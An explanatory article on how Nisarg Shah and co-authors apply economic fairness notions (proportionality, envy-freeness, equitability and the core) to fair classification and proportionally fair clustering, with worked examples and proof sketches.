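# Nisarg Shah's use of economic fairness notions in machine learning

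## The economic fairness notions and Shah's case for using them

Nisarg Shah is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. Shah works on computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision and compute that decision efficiently.

Economists and mathematicians have written formal definitions of fairness since the 1940s, mostly for dividing things among people who value them differently. Machine learning researchers started writing their own much later, as trained models began to influence who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Shah and several co-authors have applied the older definitions to two standard machine learning tasks: classification, which assigns each person to a category such as "approve" or "refuse", and clustering, which groups similar data points. Shah set out the general argument for doing so in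 *Pushing the Limits of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

### Four definitions for dividing goods

Suppose a food bank has a stock of rice and milk to share among n people, and can split both as finely as it likes. Let uᵢ(g) be the utility person i would get from the whole of good g, a number for how much i values it, and let Aᵢ(g) be the fraction of g that i receives. For each good, the fractions handed out cannot add up to more than 1. The 2023 article misprints this condition as a sum over goods, but *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*, a set of tutorial slides (Shah and Micha, 2024), gives it correctly. Utilities are additive, so person i's utility uᵢ(Aᵢ) is the sum of Aᵢ(g)·uᵢ(g) over all goods, and uᵢ(M) is what i would get from having everything.

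The oldest of the notions is proportionality, which the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus introduced in 1948 for cutting a cake. Each of the n people should get at least 1/n of the value they would place on having everything:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(M)/n for every person i.

Envy-freeness means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own:

uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i and j.

The same utility function stands on both sides, so nobody has to decide whether one person's enjoyment of milk is greater than another's. Equitability does call for that comparison, because everyone must get the same utility from their own share:

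uᵢ(Aᵢ) = uⱼ(Aⱼ) for every pair i and j.

In his guest lecture *Economic Notions of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Shah credits envy-freeness to Foley in 1967 and equitability to Pazner and Schmeidler in 1978.

The core, which Gillies proposed in 1953, extends proportionality from single people to groups. An allocation A is in the core if there is no group S, and no way B of dividing all the goods among the members of S alone, such that

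(|S|/n)·uᵢ(Bᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aᵢ) for every i in S, with at least one strict inequality.

The condition is violated if a group could have everything to itself, scale the resulting utilities down to its share of the population, and still leave some member better off and none worse off. For a group of one, this condition is proportionality. For the whole population, it requires that no other allocation could help someone without hurting anyone.

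Even with only two people, an allocation can satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose Ana values the rice at 6 and the milk at 4, while Ben values the rice at 2 and the milk at 8. If each takes half of everything, both get a utility of 5. That allocation is proportional, envy-free and equitable, but it is not in the core, because Ana could take all the rice and Ben all the milk, for utilities of 6 and 8. This second allocation is in the core and envy-free, but it is not equitable. Moving a sixth of the milk to Ana would make it equitable by bringing both utilities to 6⅔.

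Giving Ana the rice and Ben the milk also maximizes the product of their utilities, 6 × 8 = 48, which economists call the Nash welfare. Shah and Micha cite a 1974 theorem by Varian showing that, with divisible goods, any allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is both envy-free and in the core. These conditions can't always be met when goods are indivisible, as with one bicycle for two children, and much of the recent theory of fair division concerns approximations for that case.

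The core can also be defined by scaling down the group's resources instead of its utilities, so that S divides only |S|/n of each good. The two versions agree for the food bank but can differ elsewhere, and Shah prefers the resource version where there is an obvious resource to scale. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget, the resource version requires that no group of residents could take its proportional share of the money and fund projects that its members would like better.

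### Entitlement and comparison

Shah sorts these notions by the standard they use. Proportionality and the core are entitlement-based. They define what a person or group has a claim to and require the allocation to provide at least that much. Envy-freeness is comparison-based, since it judges one person's treatment against another's.

The distinction matters most when there is waste. If the food bank leaves everything in the warehouse, nobody envies anybody, but everybody gets less than their entitlement. If it hands everything out, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Person i values none of the n shares more than their own, and the shares together are worth uᵢ(M) to i, so i's own share is worth at least uᵢ(M)/n.

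In 2019, Conitzer, Freeman, Shah and Vaughan found a condition that generalizes both families. It requires that no group S could gain by dividing the goods of any group T among its own members, after the resulting utilities are scaled by |S|/|T|. When T is everybody, this is the core, and when S and T are single people, it is envy-freeness. Maximizing the Nash welfare satisfies this stronger condition too.

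Equitability, which is not in Shah's scheme, is also a comparison, but between two people's levels of satisfaction. It can disagree sharply with envy-freeness. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (2020), Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah gave an example in which one person has utility 1 for outcome A and 0 for outcome B, and a second person has the reverse. If both get B, neither envies the other, since they have the same outcome, but one has utility 0 and the other 1. Economists usually avoid comparing people's utilities because they may be on different scales. Hossain and colleagues reply that in machine learning, utility is often the probability of getting the preferred decision or a sum of money, which puts everyone's utility on the same scale.

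### The trolley and the core

Shah applies the core to the trolley problem, where there are no goods to divide. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. According to Shah, the core requires diverting it with probability 5/6.

Checking this requires a definition of the core for lotteries over outcomes that everybody shares. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) define a lottery x as being in the core if there is no group S of the n people and no other lottery y such that (|S|/n)·uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every member i of S, with strict inequality for at least one. If each of the six people has utility 1 for living and 0 for dying, and p is the probability of diversion, then each of the five has expected utility p and the person on the side track has 1 − p.

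The best outcome for the five is certain diversion, worth 1 to each. They are five-sixths of the people affected, so they are entitled to 5/6 of that value, and p must be at least 5/6. The one person is entitled to 1/6 of the value of certain survival, so 1 − p must be at least 1/6, and p can be at most 5/6. Only p = 5/6 satisfies both. Mixed groups have no complaint either. If the one person and s of the five proposed a probability q, they would need (s + 1)q ≥ 5 and (s + 1)(1 − q) ≥ 1. Adding the two gives s + 1 ≥ 6, so the group must include all six people, q must be 5/6, and nobody gains.

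Among the other notions, proportionality allows any p from 1/6 to 5/6, equitability requires a fair coin, and envy-freeness doesn't restrict the choice because all six people share one outcome. Someone who only wants to minimize deaths will always divert, since that kills one person, while the 5/6 lottery kills 1⅔ on average. Shah calls the lottery "an ethical position worth exploring" and thinks the core's real strength is that it extends the same idea to much more complicated dilemmas.

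The 2026 paper, which Shah co-wrote, casts some doubt on the example. The calculation above treats survival as a good to be shared, but one could just as well treat death as a harm to be shared. Cookson and colleagues argue that the usual core does not make sense for shared harms, such as the site of a landfill or a highway. With private chores, a group that acts alone must do all the chores itself, which is terrible for it, and scaling that burden down gives a sensible benchmark. With a landfill, a group may be unable to take on the whole burden, because any site it picks also affects outsiders.

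They propose two replacements. In the completion core, a group controls its proportional share of the probability and assumes that the rest goes to whatever is worst for each member. In the bounded-externality core, a group's claim weakens as its proposal puts more harm on outsiders. The paper doesn't apply these definitions to the trolley problem, but doing so is easy. The completion core again diverts the trolley with probability 5/6, while the bounded-externality core diverts it with probability 1/6. Under the second definition, the person on the side track can offer to take the whole harm alone, and so need not bear more than a sixth of it. The five can make the same offer, and need not bear more than five-sixths. The trolley would then hit the five people five times out of six. Few people will find that acceptable, which suggests that "proportional" does not fully specify how to share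 a harm.

### The standard metrics in machine learning

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a person and returns a class or, if it is randomized, a probability for each class. A loss function rates how bad a prediction is, here from 0 to 1, and training looks for a classifier with low average loss. The loss reflects what the bank or the court wants. A utility function adds what the applicant or defendant wants, which the loss leaves out.

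The common fairness metrics are for yes-or-no decisions. Let Y = 1 be the favourable decision, such as a loan, and let Y* be the true label, such as whether the applicant would in fact repay. For two groups G and H:

- Statistical parity: Pr[Y = 1 | G] = Pr[Y = 1 | H]. The groups receive the favourable decision at equal rates.
- Equal opportunity: Pr[Y = 1 | G, Y* = 1] = Pr[Y = 1 | H, Y* = 1]. The rates are equal among people whose true label is positive.
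- Equalized odds: the same equality holds among people with Y* = 1 and, separately, among people with Y* = 0.

Calibration concerns predicted scores rather than decisions. Of the applicants a model gives a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% in each group should repay.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in G would repay, and 30 of 100 in H. A lender with perfect foresight who approves exactly those 90 people satisfies equalized odds but violates statistical parity. Hossain and colleagues note that several of these metrics can hold together only in special cases, and that the field has not agreed on which definition is right. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) also draws on economics, but it uses models of equality of opportunity to spell out the moral assumptions behind each metric.

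### Shah's argument

Shah's case begins with people's preferences. Statistical parity and similar criteria assume that one decision is good for everyone and the other is bad. That is reasonable for loans but much less so for job advertisements, since an ad that is ideal for one person may be irrelevant to another. Shah and Micha write that applying an economic notion often requires knowing only who the people are and what they prefer.

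The notions also apply to decisions with more than two options, because people can have preferences over any set of outcomes. Shah gives the example of a court that grants bail to Black and white defendants at the same rate but sets different average amounts for the two groups. The court satisfies statistical parity but still discriminates. A definition based on how much defendants value their bail terms can account for the difference in amounts.

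The third part of the argument applies only to the core. Before measuring statistical parity, equalized odds or calibration, someone has to choose the groups, usually by race, sex or a similar attribute. Later metrics such as multicalibration cover exponentially many groups, but still not every possible one. The core covers every group, including those no one thought to list, and the strength of the protection depends on a group's size and on how much its members' interests coincide. The drawback is that a small group gets a small guarantee, even if some people think a minority is owed more than its numbers would give it, perhaps because of past discrimination.

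Shah concedes that guarantees for each individual are often too demanding. A lender has to reject some applicants, who will envy those it approves. For classification, Shah and co-authors therefore average over groups, in conditions they call group envy-freeness and group equitability.

The original notions fit better in other settings. In conference peer review, Shah uses the core to ensure that no group of researchers could get better reviews by leaving and reviewing one another's papers. For multi-armed bandits, the problem of learning by trial which of several options is best, Shah and Micha describe a method that maximizes Nash welfare. If two people benefit only from one option and a third benefits only from another, the method chooses the first option with probability two-thirds.

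Shah hopes for an overarching theory that would help designers choose or formulate the right fairness notions for any application, along with algorithms that provably satisfy them. Shah does not expect this theory to produce an "ultimate notion of fairness". Certifying that no unfairness remains would require a deep understanding of how decisions affect people in the long run, which nobody has. Each existing notion prevents one kind of harm, so a system will usually have to satisfy several, at least approximately. The article ends by calling for research into how well the notions match people's own perceptions of fairness. The lack of such evidence is a serious gap in Shah's case, since a proof that an algorithm satisfies the core means little to people who do not think the core is fair.

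Shah has since kept the argument and extended it to values other than fairness. The University of Toronto page for the tutorial, which ran again at two conferences in 2025, still recommends the core because it needs no predefined groups. In a 2024 conversation published as *Interview with Nisarg Shah* (Patel, 2025), Shah described a move from fairness to "value alignment", where the value might be fairness, safety or something else. Shah told Patel that good average performance is enough for something like translation, but that fairness and safety call for proof. One project in Shah's group concerned how to choose the people whose judgments developers use to train language models. A suitable lottery can guarantee that these people represent the wider population's values. Shah could not yet say whether any such guarantee still holds for what the trained model does.

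## Group envy-freeness and group equitability for classifiers

When everyone wants the same decision, such as a loan or bail, a lender or court can eliminate envy only by giving everyone the same chance of getting it, regardless of how likely each person is to repay or reoffend. Equitability also requires equal chances if everyone values the decision equally. Hossain and colleagues therefore apply both notions to group averages.

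Individual envy-freeness works better when people want different things and giving one person an outcome doesn't stop others from getting it. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for settings such as online advertising. A bank may advertise a card with higher fees to Bob than to Alice, and this is not unfair if Bob prefers the card's rewards. A website could eliminate envy by showing everyone their favourite ad, but it might earn more from other ads. The requirement is still strict because, unless the website randomizes, each person must see the ad they like best among those shown to anyone.

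### The group definitions

Let f be a classifier, f(x) the outcome it gives to person x, and u(x, y) the utility of outcome y for x. If f is randomized, u(x, f(x)) is an expected utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's utilities over all possible outcomes sum to 1. Now draw x at random from group G and x′ at random from group H. Group envy-freeness of G towards H means that

E[u(x, f(x′))] ≤ E[u(x, f(x))].

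The left side is the average value that members of G would place on the outcomes of members of H. If it exceeds the right side, the difference is G's group envy for H. Group equitability means that the two groups get the same average utility from their own outcomes:

E[u(x, f(x))] = E[u(x′, f(x′))].

Both definitions have approximate versions that allow a gap of up to ε. Group equitability is symmetric, but group envy-freeness is not. H can envy G even if G does not envy H, so ruling out envy in both directions takes two constraints. One constraint can be useful alone. For example, Hossain and colleagues suggest requiring that people who would repay a loan do not envy those who would default.

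The name "group envy-freeness" can mislead. In fair division, it is a stricter condition than ordinary envy-freeness because it also rules out complaints by whole groups. Here it is weaker because it only requires that there be no envy on average over all pairs. It therefore holds whenever no individual envies another, but it can also hold when some members of a group envy a great deal. Hossain and colleagues chose the name because machine learning researchers use "group fairness" for conditions that relax individual ones.

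### A bail example

To put numbers on Shah's example of a court that sets unequal bail amounts, suppose a defendant's utility is 0 for being refused bail, 0.3 for a high bail and 0.7 for a low one. The court grants bail to half of each group, so statistical parity holds for that decision, but it always sets a low amount for group A and a high amount for group B. Members of B get an average utility of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from their own outcomes and would get 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from A's, so their group envy is 0.20. Group equitability fails by the same amount, since A's average utility is 0.35.

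Whether B envies A depends on the utilities. If the court granted high bail to everyone in B, they would still envy A slightly, because a guaranteed 0.3 is less than 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. But if the utilities were 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.3 and 0.7, they would not envy A, because 0.4 is more than 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Checking for envy therefore requires an estimate of how much worse a high bail is than a low one, which isn't needed to check statistical parity.

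### How the two notions differ

The two measures agree in the bail example because everyone has the same utilities. B's members would get the same utility from A's outcomes as A's members do, so if neither group envies the other, their average utilities are equal. When tastes differ, an allocation can satisfy one notion but not the other. In the earlier example, giving two people with opposite tastes the same outcome is envy-free but not equitable. Conversely, suppose Ana values two ads at 0.6 and 0.4, Ben values them at 0.4 and 0.6, and each sees the ad that the other prefers. Both get 0.4, which is equitable, but each envies the other.

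*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers screening for diabetes, which typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Its model puts 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients above that threshold. To screen both groups at the same rate, doctors would have to screen white patients with a risk of only 1% and skip Asian patients with a risk of 2%, which would harm people in both groups. Using the 1.5% threshold for everyone violates statistical parity, but it gives each patient their better option, so nobody envies anybody. Group equitability does less well here. Since everyone already has their better option, if the groups' average utilities differ under the single threshold, equalizing them would require making some patients worse off.

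*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites experiments in which equitability was often a better predictor than envy-freeness of which allocations people considered fair. Those experiments involved dividing things among individuals, so the results may not apply to averages across large groups.

### The standard metrics as special cases

Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are special cases of both definitions. To see this, give everyone utility 1 for the favourable decision, Y = 1, and 0 for the other. A group's average utility is then the rate at which it receives the favourable decision, and G does not envy H if

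Pr[Y = 1 | H] ≤ Pr[Y = 1 | G].

H does not envy G if the opposite inequality holds. If both inequalities hold, the rates are equal, which is statistical parity. Group equitability gives the same equation directly. Applying the argument only to the members of G and H whose true label is positive gives equal opportunity. Also applying it, separately, to the members whose true label is negative gives equalized odds.

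Other utility functions give other fairness metrics. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, proposed requiring equal average "happiness" across groups, which has the same form as group equitability. They point out that if a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this requirement becomes equal accuracy across groups.

Hossain and colleagues say that both of their definitions also cover equalized financial impact, which Govind Ramnarayan proposed in 2018. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it costs some people more than others, depending on their wealth, and Ramnarayan wanted to equalize the average cost across groups instead of the error rate. Group equitability can express this if a refusal lowers each person's utility by their own cost, although each person's utilities then no longer sum to 1. Group envy-freeness cannot,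 because if the lender refuses everyone, nobody envies anybody, but the average cost may still be higher in the poorer group.

Calibration falls outside the framework because both definitions compare groups that the designer fixes in advance. Calibration is assessed among people who received the same score, and those groups depend on the classifier.

The framework also doesn't settle the conflicts between the metrics it does cover, so someone still has to decide which comparison matters. The earlier lender with perfect foresight approves 60% of G and 30% of H. H's envy is 0.3 if the designer compares the whole groups, but zero if the designer compares only people with the same true label.

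Much current research still targets the standard metrics. For example, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the most accurate classifier that approximately satisfies each of several metrics when groups combine attributes such as race and gender. The method depends on the same kind of splitting, since each metric is written in terms of approval rates among people with a given true label and combination of attributes.

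Others have tried to relate envy-freeness to these metrics. In *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, Mendez and Kampik (2026) give formal proofs about how group fairness, individual fairness and envy-freeness are related. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) presents a general framework for group metrics based on utility and theories of distributive justice. It concludes that group envy-freeness does not fit neatly into this framework, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that conclusion. One difference is that knowing how much each group values its own outcomes is not enough to check for envy.

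### Envy between separately trained classifiers

Before Hossain and colleagues, two other teams had applied envy-freeness to groups in a different way. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, started from cases where one feature predicts well for women and another for men, so that separate classifiers are more accurate than a shared one. They allow a classifier f_G for group G and another, f_H, for group H, provided that each group receives at least as many favourable decisions from its own classifier as it would from the other group's. In the notation above, G has no envy if

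E[u(x, f_H(x))] ≤ E[u(x, f_G(x))], with x drawn from G.

The left side contains f_H(x), the decision that H's classifier would make about a member of G. Hossain and colleagues instead use f(x′), the decision that a member of H actually received. In their example of how a designer could exploit the difference, f_G rejects everyone in G and f_H accepts everyone in H, although the groups are equally deserving. The designer also builds f_H to recognize members of G from their other features and reject them. Members of G would then do no better under f_H, so they have no envy under Zafar and colleagues' definition, but their envy under Hossain and colleagues' definition is 1, the maximum.

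Both earlier teams had a second condition that makes this trick harder. Zafar and colleagues define "preferred impact", under which each group must do at least as well as it would under a given classifier that satisfies parity. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, judge classifiers by their accuracy for each group. They require each group's classifier to be at least as accurate on that group as a single model trained on everyone without group labels. If everyone in both groups deserves acceptance, f_G is wrong about every member of G, so it fails this requirement when compared with any reasonable shared model.

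Ustun and colleagues had medicine in mind, and their comparison works better in that setting. A patient wants a correct diagnosis, and another patient's diagnosis may be wrong for them. Suppose half of each group is ill, and a classifier is right about 70% of G and 95% of H. A random H patient's diagnosis would be right for a G patient only half the time, so G has no group envy, even though its members get much less accurate diagnoses than H's. Group equitability would detect this gap in accuracy, and Ustun and colleagues' condition would detect whether an existing model could serve G better.

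However, group envy-freeness is easier to audit. An outsider who knows the utilities can check it from the decisions alone, which are often public, while comparing classifiers requires access to models that companies often keep private. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) extends the classifier-based version to cases where the designer has no data on sensitive attributes.

### Where the utilities come from

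Everything above assumes that the designer knows people's utilities. Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues do not see this as a serious obstacle, because methods exist for learning utilities from data, and in advertising the click-through rate is a good proxy. Their argument is less convincing for bail, where defendants do not choose among outcomes and so reveal little about their preferences.

Averaging requires utilities to be comparable across people, even for group envy-freeness, because one member's envy can cancel another's contentment. Making each person's utilities sum to 1 puts everyone on one scale, but it assumes that everyone has the same total utility at stake. In a yes-or-no loan decision where refusal is worth 0, the loan is worth 1 both to someone who would otherwise lose their home and to someone who wants a second car.

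Getting the utilities wrong can hurt the people whom the constraint is supposed to help. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, independently proposed "welfare-equalizing" fairness, which coincides with group equitability, and studied what happens when a regulator imposes it using mistaken utilities. One of their examples, scaled up to 300 applicants per group, goes as follows:

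- A bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 from each default, so it approves people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds.
- The first group has 200 applicants with a 75% chance of repaying and 100 with a 25% chance. The bank approves the 200.
- The second group has 100 applicants who are certain to repay and 200 who are certain to default. The bank approves the 100.

If a loan is worth the same to everyone, the second group is worse off. But if the regulator imposes equal opportunity, only loans to people who would repay count. The bank approves 150 of 175 such people in the first group, or six-sevenths, and all 100 in the second, so the first group is worse off by this measure. To equalize the rates, the bank could approve the 100 riskier applicants in the first group, at a cost of 75 × 2 − 25 = 125, but refusing about 14 good borrowers in the second group would cost only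 14. That would take loans away from the group that already had fewer.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that if the same group was worse off before the constraint under both the regulator's assumed utilities and the true ones, the constraint cannot lower that group's welfare. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the welfare level the bank would choose without the constraint, and falls as welfare moves away from that level. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two original levels, so the worse-off group moves up and the better-off group moves down. The proof also shows that everyone in the worse-off group who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one. Rough estimates of the utilities can be enough. For example, if each assumed utility is within a factor of 1.2 of the true one, the constraint helps whenever the groups' assumed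 welfare differs by a factor of more than 1.2² = 1.44.

This result assumes that the bank maximizes profit, knows everyone's chance of repaying and makes a yes-or-no decision. It leaves the better-off group with less, which critics of equality call "levelling down".

### Adding fairness after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a designer can adjust the outputs of any existing yes-or-no classifier to satisfy equalized odds. The adjusted decision depends only on the original decision and the person's group. With two groups, the designer chooses four approval probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision. A computer can find the best four quickly by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The designer needs data on predictions, groups and true labels, but not on any other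 features.

Hossain and colleagues prove that this approach does not extend to their definitions if the designer doesn't know the utilities. Suppose G and H have no members in common. The designer can then guarantee that G does not envy H only by giving every member of G the same lottery over outcomes, with each outcome's probability equal to its average in H. Otherwise, some member x of G receives some outcome c less often than members of H do on average. The designer cannot rule out that x cares only about c and the rest of G is indifferent among all outcomes. In that case x envies H and no other member of G offsets that envy, so the group envy is positive. To guarantee no envy in either direction, the designer must give everyone in both groups the same lottery.

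Group equitability is even more demanding. With d possible outcomes, the only classifier guaranteed to satisfy it, whatever people's utilities are, gives everyone each outcome with probability 1/d. Each person then has expected utility 1/d, because their utilities for the outcomes sum to 1. With any other classifier, the groups' average utilities would differ if each member of G wanted only their least likely outcome and each member of H wanted only their most likely one.

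The method of Hardt and colleagues avoids this problem because, for a loan or bail, the designer already knows that everyone prefers the same decision. The obstacle is therefore not knowing people's utilities, rather than adjusting the classifier after training. Pichler and colleagues confirm this for group equitability. Once the designer specifies how happy each outcome makes each person, finding the most accurate adjustment is again a linear program, even if happiness depends on features such as the size of the loan.

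Pichler and colleagues tested this on artificial loan data in which men and women are equally likely to qualify, but men request $500,000 on average and women request $550,000. Adjusting the classifier for statistical parity or equalized odds slightly widened the gap in average funding, which was $25,384 under equalized odds. Their method removed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point from 83.3%. But removing the gap is not obviously fair. If the bank approves half of the men, equal average funding means approving only about 45% of the women, who are just as likely to qualify. If they had measured happiness as the fraction of the requested loan that a person receives, equal approval rates would have met their fairness criterion.

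### Choosing the groups

Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues object to group notions in general, because an outcome can be fair on average and plainly unfair to individuals. In the bail example, suppose everyone in A has a 50% chance of low bail. Half of B, the defendants from one neighbourhood, always get low bail, and the other half never get bail. Both groups have an average utility of 0.35, so the court still satisfies group envy-freeness and group equitability.

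Adding the two neighbourhoods as groups would expose this. Hossain and colleagues let the designer use any groups, including overlapping ones, and their method can handle a very large number of pairs, but the designer has to think of the right groups. Even splitting people by true label becomes difficult when a bank offers several types of loan, because an applicant might be able to repay some types and not others. Ten types would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labels, and they leave open how to divide people in that case.

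In *Fair for All*, Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020) object to naming groups in advance. They also object to equalizing results between groups, since this can lower accuracy for a group that is easy to classify to match one that is hard to classify. They designed a randomized classifier with a guarantee for every possible group. If some available classifier would be right about everyone in a group, the randomized classifier's average accuracy on that group is at least the group's share of the population. An unidentified minority of 10% is therefore guaranteed only 10% accuracy, and they prove that no classifier can guarantee more to all such groups in every case.

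## The core as a fairness guarantee for clustering

A clustering algorithm divides n data points into k groups, often by choosing k centres and assigning each point to the nearest one. The points can be people and the centres public facilities. Suppose a region can build 11 parks for a dense city of 10,000 people and ten distant villages of 100 people each. The standard method, k-means, minimizes the total squared distance between people and their nearest centre. It places one park in the city and one in each village, because leaving out a village would add more to this total than a second city park would save. Micha and Shah (2020), who use this example in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, argue instead that, with one park for every 1,000 people, the city should get ten parks and the villages should share one.

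Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019) turned this idea of entitlement into a definition in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*. Let d(i, X) be the distance from person i to the nearest centre in X. A set X of k centres is proportionally fair if there is no group S of at least n/k people, and no possible centre y, such that

d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every i in S.

When the core is applied to clustering, the resource is the k centres, so a group that makes up 1/k of the population is entitled to one of them. In the approximate version, the α-core, a group has a valid complaint only if a new centre y would cut every member's distance to the existing centres X by more than a factor of α, meaning α·d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every member i.

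Larger groups are entitled to more centres, but Chen and colleagues note that letting them propose several at once would not change the guarantee. Suppose a group is entitled to r centres, and r new ones would bring all its members closer to a centre. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one of these is the nearest new centre for n/k or more members, and they already have a valid complaint using that centre alone.

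The argument depends on people caring only about their nearest centre. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Proportionally Representative Clustering* that if all 10,000 city residents lived at one spot, a single park there would satisfy them completely, and the other ten could go to the villages without violating the core. The core guarantees the city more parks only to the extent that its residents are spread out. That may be reasonable for parks, since a second park on the same spot shortens nobody's walk, but it is less reasonable if the centres are members of a citizens' panel, where ten representatives have more votes than one. Aziz and colleagues propose another condition that requires ten centres in this case, and an efficient algorithm that always meets it.

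### Greedy capture

Some sets of points have no clustering in the exact core, so Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that always comes within a constant factor of it. Greedy capture works as follows:

1. Start a ball of radius zero at every possible site, and grow all the balls at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains at least n/k unassigned people, open a centre at its site and assign those people to it.
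3. Keep growing the balls around open centres, and assign to them any unassigned people they reach.
4. Stop when no unassigned people remain. Each person then uses the nearest open centre, even if another one captured them.

Each new centre is assigned at least n/k previously unassigned people, so the algorithm opens at most k centres. In the park example, suppose the city consists of ten compact, well-separated neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. Balls inside the neighbourhoods reach 1,000 people first, so the algorithm opens ten parks in the city. A ball among the villages has to cover all ten villages before it holds 1,000 people, so the villages get one park.

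### Why the factor is 1 + √2, or 2 in Euclidean space

Chen and colleagues proved that greedy capture always finds a clustering in the (1 + √2)-core for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Micha and Shah gave a proof that also shows when the algorithm does better.

Suppose greedy capture returns X, and a group S of at least n/k people could complain at factor α by proposing a centre y. Let i be the first member of S that the algorithm assigned, x the centre whose ball captured i, and D the distance from x to y.

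Every member of S is more than α times closer to y than to x. Consider the set of all points that are at least α times closer to y than to x, and let A·D be the radius of the smallest ball, centred at a possible site, that contains this set. That ball contains all of S. If x's ball had needed a radius greater than A·D to reach i, the other ball would have captured n/k people first, including members of S. So d(i, x) is at most A·D. Since i is also more than α times closer to y than to x, the triangle inequality gives

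D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) < (1 + 1/α)·d(i, x) ≤ (1 + 1/α)·A·D.

A complaint is therefore possible only if (1 + 1/α)·A > 1, and the remaining task is to find A.

For a general distance measure, every point p in the set satisfies α·d(p, y) ≤ d(p, x) ≤ d(p, y) + D, so p is within D/(α − 1) of y. A ball of that radius around y contains the whole set, and A is at most 1/(α − 1). A complaint then requires (α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) > 1, which is false for α ≥ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

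With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the set is a ball of radius D·α/(α² − 1). A complaint now requires 1/(α − 1) > 1, so none is possible at α = 2. The improvement comes from moving the centre of the ball. When α = 2, a ball centred at y needs radius D to cover the set, but a ball centred D/3 beyond y needs only 2D/3. The better factor therefore requires that centres can be placed anywhere. It also depends on Euclidean distance. Micha and Shah give an example with city-block distance, the length of a route along a street grid, in which greedy capture does no better than 1 + √2.

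### How close to the core any algorithm can get

An exact solution does not always exist, even in Euclidean space. For example, suppose six people are at the corners of two equilateral triangles that have sides of length 1 and are very far apart, and three centres are to be chosen. Any two people are entitled to a centre, but at least one triangle has to rely on a single centre x.

The distances from x to the three corners add up to at least √3, the total from the center of the triangle, so the distances to the two farthest corners add up to at least 2/√3. The people at those two corners are only 1 apart, and they can propose the point that divides the line between them in the same ratio as their current distances. Both distances then shrink by the same factor, which is at least 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, so no algorithm can guarantee a better factor than that.

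The best possible factor in Euclidean space is thus between 1.155 and 2. Micha and Shah conjecture that 1.155 is achievable, and a result on a related voting problem offers some support. The problem is to choose one point so that no majority would all be much closer to some other point. Kellerhals and Peters (2025), in *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*, show that this is the core with one centre and a lower entitlement threshold, a group of more than n/(k + 1) people. The best possible factor for that problem in the plane is 2/√3, or about 1.155. However, the known proofs construct only a single point, and Kellerhals and Peters could not extend them to several centres.

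For general distances, Chen and colleagues showed that no factor below 2 can be guaranteed. Their example has two distant copies of a group of three people and three sites. Within each group, each person is at distance 1 from one site, 2 from another and 4 from the third, and their preferences form a cycle. With only three centres to place, one trio has to share a centre, as with the triangles. Wherever that centre goes, two of the three people could halve their distance by switching to the same alternative site.

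That left a gap between 2 and 2.414 for seven years. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) narrowed it in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, using a computer search to find an example that rules out any factor below 2.1508. The example does not allow centres at the places where people live. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) proves that if centres can be placed there, a 2-core clustering always exists, and that 2 is the best possible factor for general distances. For city-block distance with centres allowed anywhere, this improves the guarantee from 2.414 to 2.

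ChatGPT generated the proof after the researchers led it to solve the case of one centre. The proof begins by allowing fractions of centres. A 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf implies that some fractional arrangement leaves no group with a complaint. For each person i, let Rᵢ be the radius of the smallest ball around i that contains enough of the fractional centres to meet the entitlement threshold. The proof goes through the people from the smallest radius to the largest, and opens a centre at a person's location if their ball does not overlap any ball already chosen. There is only enough fractional mass for k such balls. Everyone else's ball overlaps a chosen ball of equal or smaller radius, so they are within 2Rᵢ of a centre. A group that could more than halve all its members' distances would therefore have had a complaint against the fractional arrangement too. The proof doesn't provide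 a fast way to find that arrangement, so greedy capture is still useful in practice.

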